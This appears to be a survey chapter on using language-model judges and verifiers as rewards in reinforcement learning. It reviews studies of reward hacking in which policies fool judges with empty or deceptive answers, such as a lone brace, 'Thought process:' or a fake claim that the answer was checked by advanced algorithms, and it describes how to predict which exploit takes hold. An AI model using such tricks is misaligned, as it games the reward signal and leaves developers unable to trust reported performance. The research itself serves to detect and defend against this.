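Math-Verify also helped little, probably because it rejects right answers written in an unfamiliar form. On easy-to-check training problems, where it works well, Math-Verify produced an average score of 39.63. The trained judge reached 41.18 on the same problems without using reference answers. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that such a judge reads the whole solution and can penalise a faulty step, whereas Math-Verify compares only final answers.

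The judge trained on checkable tasks beat a prompted version of the same model by 1.5 points when neither saw a reference. Nearly all of that lead comes from one competition, HMMT 2024, where the scores were 33.3 and 26.7. The averages across the other four competitions were 45.9 and 45.7. The two-point lead in physics is better evidence of a benefit. A policy with 8 billion parameters gained less from the trained judge, averaging 62.32 with it and 61.75 when the policy judged itself.

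Here too, a judge's static accuracy was a poor guide to how well the policy trained with it would perform. The trained judge that saw reference answers judged 92% of held-out solutions correctly, about ten percentage points more than the trained judge that didn't see them. The resulting policies scored almost the same, at 43.24 and 43.41.

Aggarwal and colleagues did not set out to measure reward hacking, and they report no false-positive rate for the judge as the policy changed. But the competition scores were based on answer keys, so a policy that had only learned to get high scores from the judge would not have gained eight points. The result supports the narrower claim that a strong judge can train a much weaker policy on mathematics without visible harm. The judge was nearly twenty times the policy's size, and developers of the largest models have no judge that much larger than the models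 they train.

### The subjective tasks used an untrained judge

RLLM presents its method as one recipe for checkable and subjective tasks, but it did not use the trained judge on the subjective ones. For those, a prompted copy of the policy compared the policy's answers in pairs. The copy was shown each pair in both orders, to offset any preference for a position, and scored each answer from 0 to 10. An answer's reward was its average score. The training data were 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

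This worked well on the usual benchmarks. The 1.7-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% using the better of two numerical reward models. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, its score rose from 6.9 to 14.7, slightly below the 15.8 it reached with one of the reward models. An 8-billion-parameter policy improved from 33.3 to 61.9 on the same prompts, compared with 57.9 using the best reward model.

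These judges were not trained to check mathematics, so the results don't show that such training improves a judge of writing. Aggarwal and colleagues expect that training them would help further, but leave the experiment to future work. It is also unclear how much the writing improved, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded the benchmarks, and a policy that learned to appeal to language models in general would score well too. The team reports no human ratings that could distinguish this from better writing.

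### Why the judge needs the policy's own answers

Aggarwal and colleagues also varied which model's solutions the judge learned from. They trained three copies of Qwen3-32B as judges with the same recipe, then used each to train the 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The policy reached a competition average of 43.41 with the judge trained on the policy's own solutions, 41.08 with the judge trained on a weaker Llama model's, and 40.41 with the judge trained on the stronger Qwen3-8B's.

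The last two results are below the 41.88 from Qwen3-32B with no judge training. Both judges had improved on held-out solutions by the models they learned from, so a developer who tested them there would have concluded that the training worked. A test on checkable tasks therefore needs answers from the policy the judge will score.

Training the judge did not help when it was as small as the policy. Qwen3-1.7B barely gained accuracy from training on its own solutions, and the policy it trained averaged 37.79, compared with 38.84 for the untrained version. In one example, the small judge accepted an interval that was too wide because it followed the solution's reasoning, while the 32-billion-parameter judge worked out the tighter bound and rejected the interval.

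But even RLLM's best judge had seen only solutions from before the policy's reinforcement learning, so its advantage may fade as the policy changes.

### Critics that go stale

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, studied this kind of change in agents that shop on a simulated website, do household tasks, run science experiments and search for answers to questions. Their method, ECHO, keeps training both the policy and a critic, which gives advice but does not set the policy's reward. The environment's scorer grades the policy's first attempt, and the critic writes eight diagnoses of what went wrong. The policy tries again with each diagnosis, and the critic earns a reward based on how much the score improves.

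To see whether the policy's mistakes changed during training, the researchers collected failed attempts from the early, middle and late stages. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the cause of each failure, and the team mapped the descriptions by similarity. On the shopping and search tasks, late failures formed clusters far from the early ones. The household and science failures overlapped more because some errors persisted throughout training, but the common types still changed.

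The team then repeated the training with a frozen critic. Final scores averaged 6.0 points lower than with an updated critic for a policy with 7 billion parameters, and 8.3 points lower for one with 4 billion. (Li and colleagues give the second figure as 9.25, which does not match the four scores they list.) On the science tasks, the smaller policy did worse with the frozen critic (68.58) than with no critic (79.14), and did best with the updated one (82.88).

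The comparison probably overstates the effect of staleness, because the frozen critic also seems to have had no training in these environments. The shopping runs separate these two problems better. In those runs, the policy paired with the frozen critic did well at first and fell behind only later, as one would expect if the critic's advice had stopped fitting the policy's mistakes.

Li and colleagues did not measure reward hacking. An outdated adviser is less dangerous than an outdated judge, because the environment still scores the second attempt correctly when the advice stops being useful, whereas a judge that no longer detects the policy's mistakes rewards them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method would have this problem if the outside scorer were biased, since the policy and critic would both learn to get high scores from it.

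### Useful feedback without reliable verdicts

If a critic must keep learning, it matters what it is rewarded for. ECHO rewards its critic only for useful advice. The critic sees the score of each attempt so, unlike a judge, it never has to decide for itself whether the attempt succeeded.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics that do not get to see the score. One model, the actor, solves a mathematics problem. The critic says whether the solution is right and suggests changes, and the actor revises it. The actor's weights stay fixed and only the critic learns. (*Debate training* uses a critic differently, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes, by having it argue against an answer before a frozen judge.)

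The researchers first rewarded the critic only for the result of the revision. They tried three formulas:

- 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong
- the same reward, minus 1 if the first answer was already right
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise

With the first two, the critic became too cautious and led the actor to keep its answers, including many wrong ones. With the third, it found fault too readily and led the actor to abandon right answers. In every case, the critic got better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other.

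The formulas help explain why. None of them rewards the critic for a correct verdict. Under the first, a critic that approves everything gets the full reward whenever the actor's first answer was right, and it loses little on wrong answers the actor could not have repaired anyway. The second subtracts an amount the critic cannot influence, so the incentive is the same. The third gives five times as much reward for a repair as for leaving a right answer alone, so when the critic is unsure, it can expect more reward from criticizing.

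Critique-RL solves this in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward of 1 when its verdict on the original solution agrees with the answer key, and its advice does not affect the reward. In the second, it earns a reward for a successful revision plus a weighted reward for a correct verdict. A KL penalty also keeps it close to the critic from the first stage.

On the MATH benchmark, with 3-billion-parameter models, the Critique-RL critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for CTRL, an earlier method that rewards only the revision. The actor solved 36.9% of the problems alone, 46.1% with the CTRL critic and 48.6% with the Critique-RL critic.

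The most relevant result for staged validation comes from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Before reinforcement learning, the critic's verdicts were right 62.0% of the time, and the first stage raised this to 68.2%. A second stage without the verdict reward and the KL penalty lowered accuracy to 61.6%, erasing the gain, while a second stage with both raised it to 69.9%. A judge can pass a test on checkable tasks and later lose the skill if its training focuses on something else. K2 and URPO both keep training the judging model on data with outside labels, which should reduce that risk.

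The skill also weakened on unfamiliar problems. On TheoremQA, which includes university-level physics and finance, a 7-billion-parameter critic gave correct verdicts 51% of the time, about twice the rate of the other critics. But the actor in that test got only 22% of the answers right, so a critic that rejected everything would have been correct 78% of the time. To be correct only 51% of the time, the trained critic must have accepted at least a third of the wrong answers, which would be a serious weakness in a judge.

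Xi and colleagues also tried one open-ended task, summarising news articles. Summaries have no answer key, so a numerical reward model replaced it in both stages. The critic learned to predict that model's scores with an average error of 0.98 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.77 for a prompted critic, and the revised summaries scored higher. However, the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final score, so the experiment had no gold evaluator.

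None of these experiments measured reward hacking. The mathematics runs offered little chance of it, because an answer key set the critic's reward and the actor never trained against the critic. The experiments are evidence about how to teach and preserve accurate verdicts, but not about whether those verdicts would hold up against a policy trying to exploit them.

### A joint training run that measured hacking

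Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test on mathematics in *Cooper*. Their judge has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the reference answer along with the solution. They trained it on 58,700 solutions that a checking program and a language model had labelled the same way. On VerifyBench, a fixed set of labelled solutions, it was right 89.42% of the time, more often than verifiers up to six times its size.

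The researchers first froze the judge and trained a policy of the same size against it. Around step 120, the average reward jumped to almost 1.0, as if the policy were solving nearly every problem. At the same time, its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%, and it finished at 29.7%. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, fell from 74.1% before training to 30.8% at the end. A Llama policy declined in the same way. The judge's scores clearly disagreed with the answer key, so this was reward hacking rather than just a disappointing benchmark result.

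In the second version, called Cooper, the judge keeps learning. After each policy update, the program picks one of the policy's answers that it can confirm is right. A language model rewrites that answer to reach a wrong result, and the program checks that the new result is wrong. The judge then trains to score the original above the rewrite. The program suits this job because it seldom accepts a wrong answer. On VerifyBench, 96% of the solutions it accepted were right, although it accepted only 63% of all the right ones.

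The hacking stopped even though the judge never trains on the policy's actual cheating attempts. It may have stopped because the two versions of an answer share most of their wording. If the policy starts adding a persuasive phrase to everything it writes, the phrase is likely to appear in both the right answer and its wrong copy, so the judge learns to ignore it. The average reward stayed near 0.5, and MATH500 accuracy reached 58.05%.

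The updated judge's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed at about 89.7% throughout, almost the same as the frozen judge's 89.42%. Static accuracy on this checkable task therefore did not show which judge was safe to train against, although one ruined its policy and the other improved it.

Cooper improved only slightly on a simple checking program. Across five benchmarks, the policy averaged 58.02% with Cooper and 57.48% when the program alone set the reward. A small gain is natural on tasks with an answer key, where developers hardly need a learned judge. Getting the same protection is harder on tasks without a key, such as essay writing, because there is no confirmed right version to pair with a wrong one. Hong and colleagues name the dependence on checking tools as a limitation.

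Some researchers update the judge without such a key. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that improves itself using the policy's latest answers. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy and judge may then adapt to each other and settle into a less visible form of reward hacking, which only a gold evaluator would reveal.

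## Mathematics verifiers that were accurate and still exploited

The frozen judge in *Cooper* marked 89% of a fixed test set correctly, yet training against it still ruined the policy. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a policy exploited a judge that had been fine-tuned to make it more accurate, but not the original version. This judge is a verifier, so it compares the policy's answer with a reference answer, which should be easier than grading without one.

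### A fine-tuned verifier and its base model

As in the RLLM and *Cooper* experiments, the checking programs that Huang and colleagues tested were too strict, and rejected about 14% of right answers. The team therefore built a hybrid in which a program marks every answer and a small language model reviews the ones the program rejects. This recovers many of the rejected right answers, but the model also reviews the rejected wrong ones, so the program's strictness offers no protection against a wrong answer that fools the model.

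The language model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. To improve it, the team had GPT-4o label answers to 1,000 problems as right or wrong. The small model then wrote several verdicts on these answers, and the team fine-tuned it on about 20,000 verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o.

Of the correct answers that the program had rejected, the fine-tuned verifier recognised 62%, compared with 49% for the base model. It was also right more often when it accepted one of the rejected answers (73% of the time, compared with 68%). The difference was much smaller for the hybrid as a whole, because the program handles most answers. On DeepScaleR, the problem set for the main training runs, 98.6% of the answers the hybrid accepted were correct with the base model and 98.3% with the fine-tuned one, so a developer who required 95% would have approved both.

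The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO and no KL penalty. At each checkpoint, it answered 1,000 of the training problems, and GPT-4o, the gold evaluator, compared the policy's answers with the references. Because GPT-4o is also a learned judge, two people marked a separate set of 1,000 answers to test it. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

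With the base model in the hybrid, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's score. The policy's average on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3, compared with 55.0 when the program alone set the reward. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward surged after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's score fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed. The best checkpoint from that run averaged 55.6.

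The same divergence appeared on two other sets of problems. It began around step 400 on harder mathematics, where the best average was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the program alone. It began around step 200 on general science questions, and the trained policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

Most of the policy's exploits were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy submitted only a brace. The verifier's written analysis treated the brace as the set {0.3} and equated a one-element set with its element, and the verifier accepted the answer. The 0.3 in its analysis had apparently come from the reference answer.

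Huang and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of non-answer on 471 problems. The table compares four of these verifiers. Precision is the share of the answers a verifier accepted that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers it accepted. Both were measured on answers that the program had rejected.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Non-answers accepted | Hacking on DeepScaleR |
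|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (base) | 68% | 49% | 12.3% | None seen |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 18.8% | From about step 450 |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 7.7% | None seen |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 0.4% | None seen |

The two most accurate verifiers caused no visible hacking, so higher accuracy was not harmful in itself. The rate at which a verifier accepts non-answers is a better guide to whether it will be hacked, but it doesn't explain every case. Fine-tuning cut the verifier's acceptance of random characters from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet the policy exploited that weakness only in the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the base model's flaws.

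The paper recommends verifiers like xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing an analysis first. It argues that a written analysis gives a misleading answer more opportunity to steer the judge. During 550 steps of training, xVerify's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score at every reported checkpoint. But experiments with much larger models showed that skipping the analysis does not by itself make a judge safe.

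### Rewards for "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began the study in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their own training runs failed. The policy was again Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times its size. The judge compared each answer with a reference and replied only yes or no. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the team gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, 94% of its outputs contained only the words "Thought Process:". The judge marked about 90% of the outputs as correct. A small KL penalty in the run did not prevent the collapse.

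The researchers then submitted ten empty answers to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The answers included a blank space, punctuation marks and openers such as "Solution" in four languages. Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These failures did not show up in ordinary accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the empty answers more than five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B, even though it was more accurate on the VerifyBench test set (94.3% against 89.1%).

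Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves, then compare their own solution with the reference instead of the policy's answer. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of the empty answers on the MATH benchmark from 78.7% to 2.8%, which supports this explanation.

That result also complicates the comparison by Huang and colleagues, who showed the question to their fine-tuned verifier but not to the base model. Some of the fine-tuned verifier's weakness may have come from its prompt.

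To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each solution, typically a statement such as that the solution will begin by identifying the insured amount. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. The 7-billion-parameter model, Master-RM-7B, accepted the ten empty answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, though none of the ten appeared in its training data. It was right 94.5% of the time on VerifyBench, so the repair did not make it reject too many correct answers.

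The added sentences account for only part of the improvement. A judge trained from the same Qwen model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone accepted 1.1% of the empty answers, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Adding the sentences mainly reduced the worst-case acceptance rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%. Training a judge to verify answers can evidently make it more robust, although Huang and colleagues found the opposite with their own data and model.

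The repair covers answers that contain only an opener or punctuation. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether it would help with phrases at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result. They tested the repaired judges only on fixed answers and did not train a policy against those judges.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a similar repair that its developers did test in training. The method, AdvJudge-Zero, searches for short strings that fool a judge, then fine-tunes the judge to reject them. Over ten runs, this reduced the average number of wrong answers rewarded from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges on two datasets. But a fresh search found new strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. A developer can probably always find another flaw this way,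 so it would help to know which flaws a policy is likely to exploit.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this by adding flaws to an otherwise perfect checker. Their policies learned to add and subtract decimal numbers, and the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy's true accuracy levelled off below its normal value. When it was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero. The policy had started writing Python-like code and making up its output, rather than just inserting the word into its usual solutions.

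These outcomes depended on how often the policy used the word before training and how large an advantage the word gave it. The checker's initial false-positive rate did not predict them, and a run could collapse even when that rate was very low.

Lyu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to flaws that real judges already have. A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. They therefore calculate each pattern's *exposure*, which is the number of rewarded examples to expect in one training step:

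exposure = answers per step × share of the policy's answers that show the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on the pattern

One of their runs shows why both factors matter. The judge was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the policy wrote 256 answers per step. Before training, it sometimes produced either of these two non-answers:

| | Claim of authority | Empty explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." | "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" |
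| Share of the policy's answers | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 61% | 90% |
| Exposure | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 |

The policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60, as exposure predicted. It had produced that claim more than three times as often as the empty explanation, so the expected number of rewards for the claim was more than twice as high. A test of the judge alone would have identified the empty explanation as the greater danger.

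How often the policy produces a pattern can be just as misleading by itself. In another pair of runs, the policy imitated a system message slightly more often than it wrote the empty explanation, but the judge accepted the empty explanation three times as often. The policy exploited the empty explanation first in both runs.

### The 36 main runs

The main experiment used 14 patterns and seven judges. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues measured each judge's false-positive rate on each pattern by submitting a standard example of the pattern for 471 problems. They measured the policy's habits from 4,000 sampled answers for each set of training problems. A checking program, hidden from the policy, provided the gold score.

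Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy showed any of the patterns, too few for the policy to learn them naturally. The team therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the non-answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The team rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so a pattern that was rare in one version was more common in another. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing the judge's false-positive rate.

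A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers that showed it, and that the judge accepted, were at least five percentage points above their starting share in two consecutive evaluations. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. Twenty-four runs used four core judges, nine used three judges held back to test whether the method would transfer, and three were control runs without planted patterns.

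In all 12 runs, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, meaning its false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy produced it. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and was the one the policy produced most often in two. In five runs, it led on neither measure.

Lyu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separated exploited patterns from the rest across the 24 core runs. They used the AUC described earlier (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one.

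| Measure before training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 |
| Frequency in the policy's answers alone | 0.847 |
| Static accuracy of the judge (lower counts as riskier) | 0.379 |

Static accuracy scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so exploited patterns tended to come from runs with the more accurate judges. This doesn't show that accuracy makes a judge exploitable, because there were only four core judges and each judge's accuracy was the same for all 14 patterns. xVerify, the most accurate of the four at 98.5%, was also the only one that no policy exploited. The false-positive rate alone did well on this measure, so exposure's main advantage is predicting which flaw the policy will exploit first.

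The core judges included the pair from Huang and colleagues. The fine-tuned verifier was again more accurate than its base model, at 97.9% versus 93.3%, and again easier to exploit. It accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the base model. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the base model in one. The policies started from the same checkpoints against both judges, so the fine-tuned verifier's higher false-positive rates account for the difference.

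Newer and larger judges can have the same kind of flaw. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but almost never accepted the other patterns. Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that the policy would not exploit this flaw in the run where "{" made up only 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples.

Exposure also helps predict when exploitation will start. In the main runs, the number of steps before the first exploit took hold was roughly 280 divided by its exposure, so doubling the exposure halved the time. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs. For the claim of authority above, the formula gave step 82, with a 90% range from 44 to 153.

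### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues trained on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy problems. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4, far above the level at which exploitation began on hard ones.

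GRPO explains much of the difference, because it gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts few of the others in its group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of all answers to easy ones. In a group of eight, an accepted exploit therefore received an advantage of about 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The judges were no more lenient on hard problems, accepting 14.7% of non-answers on both hard and easy ones.

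An exploit is also penalized when the judge rejects it, and the penalty is larger in a group where the judge accepts most other answers. The exploit's average advantage is roughly (FPR − *q*)/√(*q*(1 − *q*)), where FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on the pattern and *q* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. With an FPR of 61%, the advantage is about 1.0 when *q* is 21% and slightly below zero when *q* is 64%. On easy problems, the policy gets more reward by trying to solve them, so training discourages the exploit. When Lyu and colleagues used this average advantage in place of the false-positive rate, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

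Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO would not close the gap. The team calculated that an accepted exploit would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, and the team did not train on sets from a single source, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect. Still, the result is a warning for developers, who have good reason to train on hard problems.

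### What happens after the first exploit

Blocking the most dangerous pattern may delay exploitation very little. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern and predicted which other pattern the policy would exploit. Predictions based on exposure were right in three runs, and those based on the false-positive rate were right in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, another pattern took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first one had.

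The first exploit does not always last. The team also ran six experiments with just two planted patterns, including the example with the claim of authority. Exposure predicted the first exploit in all six, but in three of them the second pattern took over by step 300, even though its exposure before training was below 1.5.

The advantage formula also explains why one exploit replaces another. Once most answers in a group use the first exploit, the group's average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that exploit. A pattern with a higher false-positive rate then receives more than the average reward and becomes more common, as long as the policy still produces it occasionally. In a repeat of the claim-of-authority run with a different seed, the claim took hold at step 50 and the empty explanation at step 70. The false-positive rate alone predicted this replacement, although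 it had not predicted the first exploit.

All of this evidence comes from one small policy, 300-step runs and patterns the researchers already knew. In the main runs, planted non-answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The two-pattern experiments used a more realistic 3% to 3.8%, but those exploits were also planted. A larger policy might invent an exploit outside the 14 categories, such as the fabricated refusals that have fooled judges of chat responses.

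### What to measure before training

A developer should measure the judge's false-positive rate separately for each string, because averages hide large differences. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for similar strings.

The developer also needs to sample answers from the policy it will train, just before reinforcement learning begins. This takes fairly little compute: Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers for each set of problems, about 5% of the number in one training run. The developer could then group the problems by difficulty to see where the judge accepts an exploit more often than it accepts the policy's ordinary answers.

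It also matters whether the judge accepts the same wrong answer on many problems. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one chosen wrong answer to each. They compared using a different wrong answer for every problem with using the same one for all 64, and the checker's false-positive rate was identical in both cases. At the start, an average of about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when the wrong answers were different. When they were the same, it ended at 16%, although one of the ten runs accounted for much of that average.

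The difference arises because the model uses the same weights for every problem. When the checker rejects an answer on one problem, the model becomes less likely to give that answer on others, and when the checker accepts it, the model becomes more likely to. A lone brace is dangerous partly because a judge may accept it for almost any question. In the same experiment, two repairs that removed equal numbers of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart, depending on which errors they removed.

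Because the policy changes during training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the judge's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and the end, and reporting a trusted score alongside the reward. Only seven of the 58 studies they reviewed tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

Some of these checks would also work for subjective tasks. A lone brace is a bad short story as well as a bad proof, so a developer can count how often a judge of fiction rewards one. Measuring the false-positive rate for polished but empty stories is much harder, because someone first has to decide which stories are empty.

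## Frozen judges without an answer key: how much judge quality helps

The verifiers in the last section could compare each answer with a reference, but a judge of short stories must score each story without one. Wang reproduced that situation in mathematics by hiding the answer key from the judge and using the key as the gold evaluator.

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief fine-tuning on worked solutions from GSM8K, the smaller one solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger one 61%. The eight frozen judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. None had been trained specifically as a judge. Each read a problem and a solution, then answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. The reward ranged from 0 to 1 and rose with the judge's preference for "Yes" over "No", so the policy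 could earn more reward by making the judge slightly more confident. Wang trained the policies in 12 policy-judge pairings, using GRPO with no KL penalty, and ran each pairing two to four times for 150 to 250 steps.

### How deeply the policies fooled their judges

Some judges accept many more wrong answers than others before training starts, which makes their final false-positive rates (FPR) hard to compare. Wang therefore calculates a "fooled fraction":

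*h* = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the rate before training. The fraction *h* is 0 if the rate has not changed and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. With the smaller policy, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of wrong answers before training and 86% late in training. That gives *h* = (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265), or about 0.81.

The table gives the results for the smaller policy. Wang measured AUC on the policy's answers before reinforcement learning. The late false-positive rate and *h* are averages over steps 101 to 150.

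| Judge | AUC | False-positive rate, before and late | *h* | Policy's accuracy, before and at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 33% → 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
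| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |

Across the 12 pairs, the largest gain in mean held-out accuracy at any checkpoint was 0.037, about one standard error on 200 problems. Meanwhile, the judges came to accept more of the policies' answers to those same problems in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded acceptance. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, for example, the acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.91.

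### Was the judge to blame?

Accuracy could also have stayed flat because the training was too short to improve these policies. To test this, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward, using two runs per policy. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points on 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The same recipe could therefore improve this policy, but it had not done so with the judges' rewards.

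Even with the answer key as its reward, the smaller policy gained only 2.2 points in 150 steps, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9 that includes zero. Its failure to improve under a judge is therefore not evidence against the judge, but a drop in its accuracy is. The policy ended at 32% with the answer key, compared with 9% and 2% with the two weakest judges in the table.

Accuracy during training also overstated how much the policies had learned. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on training problems rose from 23% to 47%. But during training the policy picked each token at random according to its probabilities, whereas in the held-out test it always took the most probable one. Wang compared both methods at step 50 in four pairs where training accuracy had risen. In one pair, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points with random sampling, but by only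 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when it always took the most probable token. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the policy give the answers it already favoured more consistently. Rewards from the answer key had the same early effect, so an early rise in training accuracy is weak evidence of the judge's quality.

### Ordinary mistakes instead of strange strings

The policies did not exploit these judges with braces or empty openers. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly calculated that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the solution with a score of 0.82.

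Wang's team of AI agents classified 220 answers that the judge had accepted but that were wrong according to the answer key. In 127, the plan was wrong, for example because the solution left out a step. Another 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 came from misreading a number or a relationship in the problem. Five were right answers that the checking program had misread. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than the ones it rejected, so the policies were not padding their work.

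Testing the judge on a list of stock non-answers before training would not have revealed this weakness. A developer also could not easily estimate how vulnerable the judge is to each mistake, because there are too many ways to get a problem wrong. Debate training may be better suited to such errors, since its critic could point to the faulty sum.

### What a higher AUC bought

Across the 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply. The Spearman correlation between AUC and the late value of *h* was −0.69, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. The 95% interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, and should probably be wider because several pairs share a judge or a policy. Within each family, the larger judge was also harder to fool.

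Judge size was a poor predictor of the final *h* across model families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. AUC did not fully explain the differences between families either. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B had almost the same AUC, but the policy fooled the Qwen judge more.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Lyu and colleagues that static accuracy was a worse guide than guessing. The likely explanation is that the policies exploited different kinds of mistakes. Lyu's policies used non-answers, which ordinary accuracy tests seldom include. Wang measured AUC on the policy's own solutions, which already contained the kind of fluent wrong answers that later became common. Wang limits the result to untrained judges because fine-tuning made the verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiments both more accurate and easier to exploit.

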